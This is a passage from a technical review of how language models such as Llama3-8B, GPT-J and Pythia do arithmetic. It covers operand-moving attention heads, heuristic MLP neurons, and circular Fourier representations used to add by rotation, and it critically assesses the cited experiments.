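| Layer 14, head 19 | 62.7% | 92.5% | 93.2% | 51.3% | 13.8% |

Head 22 of layer 17 matters most for addition and subtraction, and head 19 of layer 14 matters most for division. No single head matters much for multiplication, since removing even the most important one reduced one-digit accuracy only from 93.0% to 86.7%. This is consistent with Llama3-8B, where multiplication needs more heads. Different heads also matter for different operations in GPT-J, where removing head 9 of layer 13 reduced subtraction accuracy from 78.6% to 41.8% but addition accuracy only from 97% to 94%.

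Yu and Ananiadou argue that these heads store the parameters for one-digit facts such as 5 + 2 = 7. Llama-7B reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, so it answers "15+32=" with "4" and then "7". Removing head 22 of layer 17 reduced accuracy by a similar proportion in one-, two- and three-digit addition. The reduction was also similar for digits that involve a carry (57.1%) and digits that don't (59.2%). This suggests that the head does not specialise in carrying, but a head that only delivers an operand would produce the same results, because every digit of the answer depends on the operands.

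Their more detailed account of "3+5=" has four stages:

1. *Feature enhancing.* Neurons in the lower MLP layers, such as neuron 2258 of layer 11 and neuron 4072 of layer 12, add information at the positions of "3" and "5".
2. *Feature transferring.* Attention layers move this information to the last position and convert it into a form that the logit lens can decode as number words.
3. *Feature predicting.* With the help of head 22 of layer 17, the transferred information activates later neurons that promote "8", including neuron 5769 of layer 19, neuron 7164 of layer 25 and neuron 3696 of layer 28.
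4. *Prediction enhancing.* The lower of these neurons activate the higher ones. The value vector of the layer 19 neuron aligns with the keys of the other two, so its output increases their activations, and all three raise the logit of "8".

The evidence for the first stage is good. Yu and Ananiadou selected 1,953 of the 176,128 neurons in layers 0 to 15 whose value vectors produce number or operation words once an attention layer has transformed them. Switching off these neurons cut one-digit addition and subtraction accuracy by 53.9%, compared with 2.6% for the same number of random neurons. For the third stage, removing the head lowered the layer 25 neuron's activation from 8.44 to 2.08 and the layer 19 neuron's from 3.79 to 1.28.

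The fourth stage has less support. Switching off the lowest of the 99 most important neurons reduced the activations of the important neurons by 15.8% across one-digit sums and subtractions, but by only 1.3% for division and 1.9% for subtraction in GPT-J. Yu and Ananiadou report no comparison with switching off a random neuron in the same layer. The 99 neurons also explain less outside Llama-7B's addition and subtraction. Keeping only those late neurons reduced accuracy by 3.9% in those two cases, but by 48.7% for division and 37.5% for subtraction in GPT-J. The detailed chain for "3+5=" may not hold across operations and models, though the general order of events may.

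### How late the transfer can happen

The heads that carry the operands in Llama3-8B are in layers 15 and 16, halfway through the model. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model needs any exchange of information between positions before then. They replaced each position's vector after the first 15 layers with an average over prompts that had the same token there and the same operators, but different numbers elsewhere. In "42 + 20 + 15 =", the vector at 20 could then still represent 20 as a number in a sum, but contained nothing about 42.

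In the experiment, the last position could attend to every other position in layers 15 and 16, while the other positions could attend only to themselves. From layer 17 on, the last position could also attend only to itself. All positions could still attend to the marker that opens the text, because removing that attention severely damaged the model's performance.

This stripped-down Llama-3-8B still solved 99.5% of the three-number additions that the full model solved. Extending the averaging by one more layer made accuracy collapse, and the last position needed both transfer layers. The operand positions never receive information from one another, so the stripped-down model can't add 42 and 20 at an earlier position and then add 15; it has to do all the adding at the last position.

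The intact model may not work this way, since a model can still work without something it normally uses. Mamidanna and colleagues therefore also cut connections in the full model. Blocking the last position's attention to earlier tokens in layer 15 alone reduced accuracy on every task, and doing so in layer 16 reduced it on all but two. When they removed 59 of the 64 heads in these two layers, the model kept 98.8% accuracy on three-number additions. The five remaining heads included head 21 of layer 16 and head 13 of layer 15, the two that Nikankin and colleagues had identified.

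However, the test does not show when the operator moves. All the averaged prompts used the same operators, so the average at the last position could already contain the plus sign. The operator can therefore move early, as it does through head 2 of layer 2, even if the operands move late.

The late transfer also works less well on other problems. The stripped-down model kept 98.7% of the two-number subtractions that the full model solved, but only 85.4% of the additions and 71.0% of the multiplications. It lost no additions written as phrases such as "The sum of 3 and 4 is", so the bare format, rather than the arithmetic, may have caused the losses in addition. The stripped-down model failed almost completely on word problems and code. In Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, the transfer had to start at layer 9 and last seven or eight layers, and the models still kept only about 62% and 65% of the solved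 additions, respectively. For GPT-J, this longer window overlaps with the attention layers that Stolfo and colleagues found.

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, located the end of the transfer more precisely for additions with three-digit answers in Llama-3-8B. Yan counts layers from 1, but the layer numbers here count from 0, as in the other two papers. Switching off all attention from layer 16 onwards reduced accuracy to about 0%, but switching it off from layer 17 onwards left it at 99.9% or higher. Yan also replaced the last position's residual stream with the one from another addition. The model always gave the other addition's sum when the replacement was made after layer 16, but never when it was made one layer earlier.

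Another of Yan's results is harder to reconcile with the circuit. If head 13 of layer 15 has already delivered the second operand to the last position, overwriting all the other positions after that layer should produce an answer that mixes the two problems. Yan reports that the model still gave the other problem's sum about 99% of the time. Layer 16 may fetch the second operand again, or the rate may be lower at layer 15 alone, since the 99% figure combines all the earlier layers.

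### Do heads or MLP layers hold the arithmetic?

Yu and Ananiadou write that arithmetic ability resides in a limited number of heads, while Nikankin and colleagues place the computation in MLP neurons. Much of this disagreement comes from what they measured. Switching off a head shows that the model needs it, but not whether the head stores a fact or delivers an operand. In Yu and Ananiadou's own four-stage account, the neurons that promote "8" are in late MLP layers, and the head helps activate them.

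For addition in Llama3-8B, the evidence suggests that the MLP layers compute the answer. The answer cannot be decoded with the probes before layer 16, and Yan's result shows that the model needs no attention after that layer. An attention head is also unlikely to store a fact such as 3 + 5 = 8. Once its attention weights are set, a head adds separate contributions from the positions of "3" and "5", whereas an MLP neuron can respond to their combination.

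Head 22 of layer 17 matters much more for addition than for division, which simple copying does not explain, since both operations need their operands. The head may attend to the operands only when the operator is a plus or a minus, or it may write them in a form that the neurons for division don't use. *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024) describes some heads that attend mainly to operands and others that attend mainly to operators, so information about the operation could reach the last position early enough to influence a later head.

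Heads may also select which operands to copy. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) splits the attention of Llama-3.1-8B into finer units and plots each unit's activity over a grid of 100 × 100 additions. The arithmetic units copy only certain operands, according to several unrelated heuristics. If ordinary heads combine many such units, some of the pattern detection happens while the heads copy operands, before the late MLP layers produce the answer.

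Llama-7B also processes numbers as single digits, while Llama3-8B processes each number as a whole, so their attention heads may have different functions. Patching head 22 of layer 17 between two sums with the same result, as Stolfo and colleagues did with whole attention layers, would help determine whether the head carries operands or the result.

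## Arithmetic neurons that respond to simple number patterns

When Llama3-8B is given "226-68=", the vector at the equals sign contains information about both numbers and the minus sign by layer 16, and the MLP layers from there on turn it into 158. Only a small part of these layers seems to matter for any one operation. Nikankin and colleagues (ICLR 2025) patched neurons in the last 16 layers one at a time and ranked them by their average effect on the answer. The circuit still had high faithfulness when they kept only the top 200 neurons in each layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, and replaced the activations of the rest with averages.

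They did this separately for each operation, which gives four sets of 3,200 neurons. On average, the neurons that two sets share make up 54% of the two sets combined. That is about 2,240 neurons, or 70% of each set, so Nikankin and colleagues overstate the difference when they conclude that roughly 45% of the important neurons are unique to one operation.

### What the neurons respond to

To see what a neuron responds to, Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on pairs of operands from 0 to 300 and drew the neuron's activation at the equals sign as a grid, with one operand on each axis. A neuron that responds to small first operands shows up as a stripe along one edge, and a neuron that responds to a range of results shows up as a diagonal band. From such grids they defined five types of heuristic:

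| Type | The neuron is active when | Example from Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | an operand or the result lies in an interval | Layer 31, neuron 9208: sums from 240 to 270 |
| Modulo | an operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | Layer 30, neuron 9988: multiplications involving multiples of 13 |
| Digit pattern | an operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | Layer 31, neuron 2919: sums with 6 as the tens digit |
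| Identical operands | both operands are the same number | Layer 30, neuron 8806: a number minus itself |
| Multi-result | the result is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | Layer 24, neuron 9306: quotients of 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

A neuron can belong to several types. Neuron 12521 of layer 21, for example, responds to even products between 150 and 180. A heuristic can also narrow down the answer without any multiplication. If either factor is a multiple of 13, so is the product, and the ten numbers that the multiples-of-13 neuron's value vector promotes most, such as 364, 585 and 936, are all multiples of 13.

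Nikankin and colleagues call a heuristic *direct* if the neuron's activation depends on both operands and its value vector promotes the matching results. The neuron in layer 24 that responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 is direct. In an *indirect* heuristic, the activation depends on a single operand, and the value vector often provides information for later layers instead of promoting results. Neuron 10226 of layer 16 responds to small operands in addition, but the number tokens it promotes most include 922, 169 and 322, which have no obvious connection to small sums. The logit lens may fail to decode this neuron.

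A neuron that detects subtraction results between 150 and 180 needs only a rough estimate of the difference. If the residual stream contains the approximate sizes of both operands, the neuron's key can give the first a positive weight and the second a negative one. Llama's MLP layers multiply two such weighted sums, so one could switch the neuron on at about 150 while the other brings its activation back to zero at about 180. The activation grid alone doesn't show whether the neuron uses this possible mechanism.

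### How small boosts add up to 158

The neuron for results between 150 and 180 leaves 31 candidates for "226 - 68 =". Suppose a second neuron responds to results that end in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit both patterns. Dividing these numbers by 3 leaves remainders of 2, 0 and 1, so a third neuron that responds to a remainder of 2 would single out 158. The second and third neurons are hypothetical, but Nikankin and colleagues found neurons of both types.

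Neurons don't eliminate candidates, though. They only raise or lower logits. Suppose that each neuron adds 0.5 to the logit of every number with its property, and that the numbers from 0 to 999 all start at 0. The table gives the resulting logits, first with one neuron for each property and then with ten:

| Number | From 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 | Logit, one neuron each | Logit, ten neurons each |
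|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | 1.5 | 15 |
| 168 | yes | yes | no | 1.0 | 10 |
| 161 | yes | no | yes | 1.0 | 10 |
| 128 | no | yes | yes | 1.0 | 10 |
| 148 | no | yes | no | 0.5 | 5 |

With one neuron for each property, 158 has the highest logit but a probability of only 0.3%. Its logit is just 0.5 higher than those of 44 other numbers, and hundreds more are close behind, so small effects from other components could easily overturn its lead. With ten neurons for each property, the lead grows to 5 and the probability rises to 76%. With twenty, the probability reaches 99.8%. In a real model the boosts vary in size and the patterns have blurred edges, but many weak boosts can still give one number a high probability if they overlap on it.

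### How neurons get their labels

Nikankin and colleagues automated the labelling with a rule that compares two lists of prompts. To test whether a neuron $n$ implements a heuristic $H$, they proceed as follows:

1. They list all prompts that fit $H$. For subtractions with operands up to 300 and a result between 150 and 180, there are $k$ = 4,216 of these.
2. They rank all prompts for the operation by the neuron's activation. For a direct heuristic, they first multiply each activation by the logit that the neuron's value vector gives to the correct result, so the ranking reflects how much the neuron supports the right answer.
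3. They take the top $k$ prompts from this ranking and calculate what share of them fits $H$:

$$\text{score}(n, H) = \frac{|P_H \cap T_k(n)|}{k}$$

Here $P_H$ is the list of prompts that fit the heuristic, and $T_k(n)$ is the list of the neuron's top $k$ prompts. The neuron gets the label if the score reaches 0.6, which in this example requires 2,530 of the 4,216 prompts. By this rule, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation got at least one label. The researchers could not identify a pattern in the activation grids of the other 9%, although these neurons may also be part of the bag of heuristics.

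There is no independent record of which neurons implement which heuristics, so Nikankin and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.6 by estimating false matches and missed matches by hand. They don't report how often randomly chosen neurons would get a label, which makes the 91% hard to interpret. Part of this baseline follows from simple counting. If a neuron's activation has nothing to do with a heuristic, its top $k$ prompts are an arbitrary sample, and its expected score is the share of all prompts that fit the heuristic. For operands from 0 to 300 and results of at most three digits, these shares are:

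| Operation | Heuristic | Expected score of an unrelated neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | Result between 150 and 180 | 0.09 |
| Addition | First operand between 0 and 100 | 0.34 |
| Addition | Even result | 0.50 |
| Multiplication | First operand between 0 and 100 | about 0.8 |
| Division | Result between 0 and 100 | above 0.99 |

The threshold of 0.6 is therefore hard for narrow heuristics to meet and very easy for broad ones. As published, the rule would label every division neuron as responding to results between 0 and 100, because nearly all quotients fall in that range. Nikankin and colleagues list this label for one division neuron, but they also show a division neuron that got no label, so their program must be stricter in some way than the published description. Running the program on random neurons would show how strict it is.

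The large number of possible labels further raises the chance of a match. The modulo type alone has 83 remainder classes for each operand and for the result, and a neuron needs to match only one. The multi-result type is even more flexible, since Nikankin and colleagues choose its two to four numbers from the neuron's own top prompts.

A label can also suggest a sharper pattern than the neuron has. For example, a neuron whose activation in addition falls as the sum of the operands rises would score about 0.65 for "first operand between 0 and 100", although its activation doesn't change abruptly at 100. With direct heuristics, a neuron could get a label mainly because of its value vector. If a neuron promoted the numbers from 150 to 180 and had the same positive activation on every prompt, multiplying activations by logits would still rank subtractions with those results highest. That neuron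 would not be among the top 200, because patching a constant activation changes nothing, but a neuron whose activation varies for some other reason could still get the label.

Naganna and colleagues applied the same method and threshold to Llama-3-8B neurons that matter in all three of equations, code and word problems. They labeled all 733 of these neurons for multiplication and 95% for subtraction, but only 76% for addition and 55% for division. In ordinary addition prompts, the most common labels were for the digits of the result, followed by its remainder and its range. No neuron got the identical-operands label for addition.

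Some of the labels may also reveal little about how the neurons differ. When Naganna and colleagues shuffled the sets of labels among the neurons as a control, two randomly matched sets still overlapped by 57% on average for multiplication, compared with 32% for addition. Many multiplication neurons therefore have similar broad labels, such as "result range".

### Removing neurons by type and by prompt

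The labels are more convincing if they predict which prompts the model will do worse on when the labeled neurons are turned off. For each heuristic, Nikankin and colleagues took 100 correctly answered prompts that fit it and 100 that don't. For example, "226 - 68 =" fits "first operand even". They then set the activations of all neurons labeled with the heuristic to zero and measured accuracy again on both groups.

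For most heuristics, accuracy fell more on prompts that fit the heuristic than on prompts that did not. On those that fit, it dropped by an average of 29 points from 95%. The starting figure is puzzling because the model had answered all the chosen prompts correctly, but it matches the model's reported average accuracy on arithmetic in general. Comparing the two groups is a good control for the general damage that setting activations to zero can cause, because both groups undergo the same ablation and such damage alone should not harm one more than the other.

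Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons why the drop isn't larger. Some neurons don't respond to every prompt their label covers, so they contribute nothing to the ones they miss. Each prompt also fits several unrelated heuristics, so when the neurons for one are removed, the others still support the answer. In the invented example, removing all ten last-digit neurons would lower the logit of 158 from 15 to 10, tying it with nine other numbers between 150 and 180. If only half of them were removed, 158 would still have the highest logit.

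In a second experiment, the researchers removed neurons from several heuristics at once, choosing the neurons separately for each prompt. For "226 - 68 =", these would be neurons whose labels match 226, 68 or 158. They removed the neurons with the highest classification scores first. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of random neurons whose labels did not match the prompt. The result also held in Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, though the effect was weaker in the last two.

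This is good evidence that the labels help identify the neurons a given answer depends on. However, the neurons that matched the prompt had the highest classification scores for their heuristics, while the control neurons were chosen at random. If neurons with clear patterns have larger effects on all prompts, that could explain some of the difference. High-scoring neurons whose labels don't match the prompt would be a stricter control.

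The experiment also doesn't show that the neurons work independently. The researchers used the correct result to choose which neurons to remove, and many neurons with matching result labels directly promote that result. Removing them should lower accuracy whether they are separate heuristics or the last step of a more organised procedure. The partial drop in the first experiment is more specific evidence for the bag of heuristics, because it shows that the model can often answer correctly without one whole type of heuristic.

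### Why the model gets some answers wrong

Llama3-8B correctly answers 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of divisions when the operands are at most 300 and the result is a single token. Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for the errors. Too few heuristic neurons might match the prompt, or enough might match but some might fail to activate or contribute too little to the correct answer.

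Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correctly answered prompts with 50 incorrectly answered ones. The incorrectly answered prompts fit more heuristic neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. The researchers then added up the neurons' contributions to the logit of the correct answer, using each neuron's activation and the logit in its value vector. The total was slightly higher for the correctly answered prompts, so the researchers favour the second explanation.

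The evidence for this explanation is thin, since the difference was small and the sample contained only 100 prompts. The outcome also depends on how much support the wrong answers get. If 158 gets 12 points from the heuristic neurons and 168 gets 13, the model may answer 168. If 158 gets only 10 points but no other number gets more than 8, the model may still answer 158. Comparing each correct answer with the wrong answer the model gave instead would test the explanation more directly. It would also show whether the wrong answers share properties with the right ones, such as the last digit, as they should if they come from heuristics.

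### How the heuristics develop during training

A model could learn arithmetic by one method and later replace it with another. Nikankin and colleagues looked for signs of this in Pythia-6.9B, which has public copies from many stages of training. They analysed copies at intervals of 10,000 training steps, from step 23,000 to the final copy at step 143,000. The copy from step 23,000 was the earliest they examined that was reasonably good at arithmetic.

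The share of final heuristic neurons that already had their final labels rose gradually over training. At each earlier stage, the model also had heuristic neurons that later lost their labels, but those that kept their labels to the end accounted for an average of 79% of all heuristic neurons' contribution to the circuit's performance.

The researchers then repeated the prompt-by-prompt ablation on each copy, using 50 correctly answered prompts per operation. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, while removing randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less. On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues say that this result makes a separate, algorithm-based mechanism unlikely.

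That conclusion applies only to the period studied. By step 23,000 the model had completed 16% of its training, so an earlier mechanism could have appeared and disappeared before then. Pythia-6.9B is also poor at arithmetic even when fully trained. It gets 30% of additions, 27% of multiplications and only 4% of subtractions right. Its 75% in division overstates its ability, because the answer to half of the division prompts is 0. Llama3-8B is far more accurate and may not have developed its heuristics as gradually.

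### Changing one digit of the answer

Removing neurons shows that the model depends on them, but a damaged model could fail for many reasons. Changing the neurons' activations to produce a specific wrong answer is a harder test. In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried this on additions in Llama3-8B. They used activation patching to find the 320 most important neurons in layers 16 to 31. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing 320 random neurons resulted in 92.1%.

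Du and colleagues used only heuristics about the digits of the result, such as "ends in 6" or "has 3 as the tens digit". With these alone, the 0.6 rule labeled only 66 of the 320 neurons, so they needed another way to find the neurons for each digit. The low count is compatible with the 91% that Nikankin and colleagues reported, because Du and colleagues left out range, modulo and operand labels.

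Du and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict a digit of the result from the activations of all 320 neurons. It was right more than 90% of the time on new prompts. The classifier gives every neuron a weight for every digit, and they ranked the neurons by the size of these weights. To change a final 6 into a 7, they set the top 50 neurons for 6 to zero and set the top 50 neurons for 7 to their average activations on sums that end in 7. For "120+16=", the model then answers 137 instead of 136.

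This worked in 81.4% of cases for the ones digit and 68.1% for the tens digit. For the hundreds digit it worked in only 39.0%, even with 100 neurons instead of 50, and it almost never worked when the original hundreds digit was 0 or 1. The success rate also depended on the two digits involved. Changing a final 0 into 1 worked 98.6% of the time and changing it into 9 worked 93.4% of the time, but changing it into 4 worked only 29.9% of the time. The high rate for 9 would make sense if the model represents final digits as points on a circle, where 0 sits between 9 and 1.

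To find out why the top-ranked neurons work well, Du and colleagues measured how clearly each neuron separates one digit from the others:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\mu_d - \mu_{\text{other}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_{\text{other}}^2}}$$

Here $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activation on sums with digit $d$, and the other two symbols describe its activation on the remaining sums. Higher-ranked neurons generally separated their digit more clearly. But choosing neurons by this measure worked less well than choosing them with the classifier. The classifier considers all 320 neurons together, so it can use combinations that are informative even if the individual neurons are not.

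These results strengthen the causal claim because the interventions produced the intended error instead of just any error. They are weaker evidence that each neuron follows a simple rule. Intervening on as many as 100 neurons at once could change the digit even if the information about it were spread across all of them. Changing the ones digit was also less successful for subtraction in Llama3-8B (61.4% of cases, with 150 neurons) and for addition in Llama3.2-3B (49.4%) and Llama3-70B (42.3%).

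Du and colleagues also corrected 213 of 388 answers with a wrong ones digit by changing the neurons' activations. This is not yet a practical way to improve arithmetic, because choosing which neurons to change requires knowing the right digit.

### Are these the right categories?

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the heuristic types from patterns that people can recognise. The model may divide up the problem differently. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, grouped neurons by the digit position they help to calculate. They looked for neurons whose activations distinguish between single-digit additions at one position, such as 7 + 1 in the ones place of "347 + 231". To test a group, they replaced its activations with those from another sum. Replacing the ones group's activations with those from "261 + 512", which equals 773, changed the model's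 answer to "347 + 231" from 578 to 573.

In Llama3-8B, such replacements produced exactly the intended addition answer in 51% of cases for the ones digit, 33% for the tens digit and 68.5% for the hundreds digit. Baeumel and colleagues excluded sums with carries from these tests, which makes it easier to treat the digits separately. Their groups are much larger than the circuit of 200 neurons per layer. On average, 60.3% of the neurons in a layer belonged to a group for one of the three positions. A neuron can respond differently to different digits without much affecting the answer, which may explain part of the difference in size.

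A neuron labeled "result ends in 8" could fit either set of categories. It may also detect either a property of the result or a property of the operands. The last digit of 226 − 68 depends only on the final 6 and the final 8, so a neuron that responds to every pair of final digits that gives 8 is active on exactly the same prompts as one that responds to results ending in 8. The activation grid therefore can't show whether the neuron computes the last digit from the operands or gets it from an earlier neuron.

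Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied a similar ambiguity in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. They looked at geometric patterns in the whole residual stream at the equals sign, not at single neurons. For each concept, such as the last digit of a product, they checked whether its pattern became clearer or weaker when they removed the directions for related concepts, such as the last digits of the factors. In 81% of 1,330 cases, the pattern did not become clearer, so they concluded that it came from the related concepts. This percentage is inflated because it includes cases where the removal made no difference. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about naming a neuron after the first pattern that fits.

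The evidence for the five heuristic types also comes only from models that represent a number such as 226 as one token. Baeumel and colleagues found similar position-specific groups of neurons in Gemma 2 9B, which tokenizes each digit separately, but they did not test whether those neurons fit the five types.

Restricting the analysis to correctly answered prompts excludes 3% of addition prompts for Llama3-8B but 96% of subtraction prompts for Pythia-6.9B. The subtraction circuit for Pythia-6.9B therefore describes how the model reaches its rare correct answers, and different neurons could produce most of its output. For every model, the analysis also excludes prompts whose answers are longer than one token, including those with negative answers.

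## Periodic representations of numbers and addition by trigonometry

Digit-changing experiments by Du and colleagues suggest that Llama3-8B may arrange the ten possible final digits in a circle. Other researchers have looked for such circles directly in the vectors that models use to represent numbers. A model that stores numbers on circles could add them by rotation, which would be more orderly than summing the effects of separate heuristics. The evidence for rotation is very strong in tiny networks but mixed in pretrained language models.

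### Adding by rotation

A number $n$ can be represented on a circle with period $T$ by the point at angle $wn$, where $w = 2\pi/T$. The point's coordinates are $(\cos wn, \sin wn)$. With a period of 10, adding 1 to the number moves the point by 36°, so 7, 17 and 127 share a point, which depends only on their last digit. A *Fourier feature* is a component of a number's representation that repeats with a fixed period.

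Adding $b$ to $a$ means turning the point for $a$ through a further angle $wb$. That turn moves the point $(1, 0)$ to $(\cos wb, \sin wb)$ and the point $(0, 1)$ to $(-\sin wb, \cos wb)$. The point for $a$ is $\cos wa$ times the first plus $\sin wa$ times the second, so it moves to

$$\cos wa\,(\cos wb, \sin wb) + \sin wa\,(-\sin wb, \cos wb)$$

Reading off the two coordinates gives

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
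$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \cos wa \sin wb + \sin wa \cos wb$$

A network can therefore find the point for the sum by multiplying and adding four stored values. To score a candidate answer $c$, it can use a similar identity:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos wc + \sin(w(a+b))\sin wc$$

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ and $a+b$ fall on the same point. The values $\cos wc$ and $\sin wc$ are fixed for each token, so the unembedding matrix can store them.

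In the sum 47 + 85 = 132, each number can be represented as an angle on a circle. With a period of 10, each step is 36°, so 47 is at 252° and 85 is at 180°. These angles add up to 432°, which is the same as 72°, the point for 2. This gives the last digit but doesn't distinguish 132 from 2, 12 or any other number ending in 2. With a period of 100, each step is 3.6°, and the angles 169.2° and 306° add up to 475.2°, which is the same as 115.2°, the point for 32. This gives the last two digits, so only the hundreds remain unknown.

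The longer period may seem to make the shorter one redundant, but its points are very close together. An error of 5° on the circle with period 100 would make 131, 132 and 133 all plausible, while the same error on the circle with period 10 would not change the digit. The table shows the scores for several candidates if every circle has equal weight:

| Candidate | Period 10 | Period 100 | Both | With periods 2 and 5 as well |
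|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 133 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.81 | 1.12 |
| 137 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 142 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.81 | 3.81 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

The components with periods 2 and 5 score the correct answer, 132, well above 133, but they can't distinguish it from 142 because the difference of 10 is a multiple of both periods. None of the four periods can distinguish 132 from 32, so the model also needs some information about the size of the answer.

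### Small models trained on modular addition

Rotation suits modular addition, which wraps around like a clock. Modulo 12, for example, 10 + 3 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. After long training, it also answered almost all the other pairs correctly.

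The network placed the numbers on five circles, with frequencies $w = 2\pi k/113$ for $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Any one circle gives each of the 113 numbers its own point, but with one circle alone the best wrong answer would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The waves from the five circles peak together only at the right answer, so their sum separates it much better from the wrong ones. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) describes the same effect in an even simpler network.

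Nanda and colleagues also found the multiplication step. Along one direction in the MLP activations, the value was close to $44.6\cos wa\cos wb - 43.6\sin wa\sin wb$, which is almost exactly $44\cos(w(a+b))$ by the angle-addition identity. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the network much worse. Keeping only those five reduced its loss by 70%, so the other components were slightly harmful noise.

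Nanda and colleagues found that the network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the rotation mechanism, and finally lost the memorised answers. Nikankin and colleagues looked for this kind of replacement in Pythia-6.9B and did not find it.

However, circles in the embeddings do not show which method a network uses. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two small networks to add modulo 59. Both learned circles, but only one, a standard transformer, added by rotation, the method they call the Clock. The other always gave equal attention to every position, which deprived it of an easy way to multiply the two inputs. It learned a method they call the Pizza, which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' points:

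$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies towards 8. Both pairs sum to 4 modulo 12, and all pairs with that sum have midpoints on the line through 2 and 8. To find this sum, the network therefore only has to identify the line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which simple neurons compute easily.

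The Pizza fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoints of 5 and 11 and of 1 and 7 are both at the centre, although the first pair sums to 4 and the second to 8. The method therefore predicts weaker logits for such pairs, through an extra factor:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

When Zhong and colleagues restricted the equal-attention network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. Accuracy was 32.8% with a single circle and 91.4% with three, because the circles fail on different inputs and can compensate for one another.

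A rotation mechanism can also work as part of a longer computation. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19", again modulo 59. The second attention layer fetches the value of each variable, and the MLP layer then adds the two values. The MLP received nearly the same input whether a problem named a variable or gave the number itself. The components that do the addition were right 99.94% of the time when isolated and given two numbers directly. The input to each neuron was the sum of two waves, one a function of each number, as expected if the network uses circles. The detailed analysis covers a single training run.

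### Size and remainders in pretrained models

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to add numbers up to 260 with 99.7% accuracy. They found that the model uses circles, even though it has less obvious reason to do so for ordinary addition, which doesn't wrap around. They took the logits that each layer contributes to the numbers from 0 to 520 and broke them down into waves. For "Put together 15 and 93", the MLP in layer 33 contributed higher logits to all even numbers, while other MLP layers contributed higher logits to numbers near the right answer, 108. The strongest short waves had periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

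They interpret this as a division of labour in which long waves (low frequencies) approximate the size of the answer and short waves (high frequencies) determine its remainders. To test this, they removed either the waves with periods longer than about 10 or the shorter ones from the layers' outputs, and measured accuracy again:

| Layers filtered | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
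|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

When long waves were filtered out of the MLP layers, the model usually got the last digit right but missed by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100. When short waves were filtered out of the attention layers, it missed by less than 6. The size estimate therefore comes mainly from the MLP layers. The remainders depend more on attention, but the MLP layers must contribute to them too, because filtering short waves out of both did much more damage than filtering them out of attention alone.

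If attention heads mainly deliver the operands, it would be surprising for them to help find remainders. But a late head can also copy a result that earlier MLP layers wrote at the last position. Filtering that head's output would then remove the remainder even though the head didn't compute it.

The circles in GPT-2 XL came from pretraining. A copy trained only on addition, from random weights, had no circles and reached 94.4% accuracy, with many of its wrong answers off by one. The smaller model GPT-2 small reached 54.0% from random weights, but 100% when Zhou and colleagues gave it the pretrained number embeddings and trained everything else from scratch. Their evidence from models without fine-tuning is weaker. GPT-J and Phi-2, prompted with four solved examples, had similar waves in their logits, and 93% and 73% of their wrong answers, respectively, were off by a multiple of 10. However,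 Zhou and colleagues did not report removing the waves from either model.

### Helices and a Clock-like method

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models without fine-tuning. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J scored 80.5%, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. Pythia's score is much higher than the 30% that Nikankin and colleagues report, probably because Kantamneni and Tegmark used smaller operands and a prompt that tells the model to output only a number.

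They represent a number $a$ with nine values:

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

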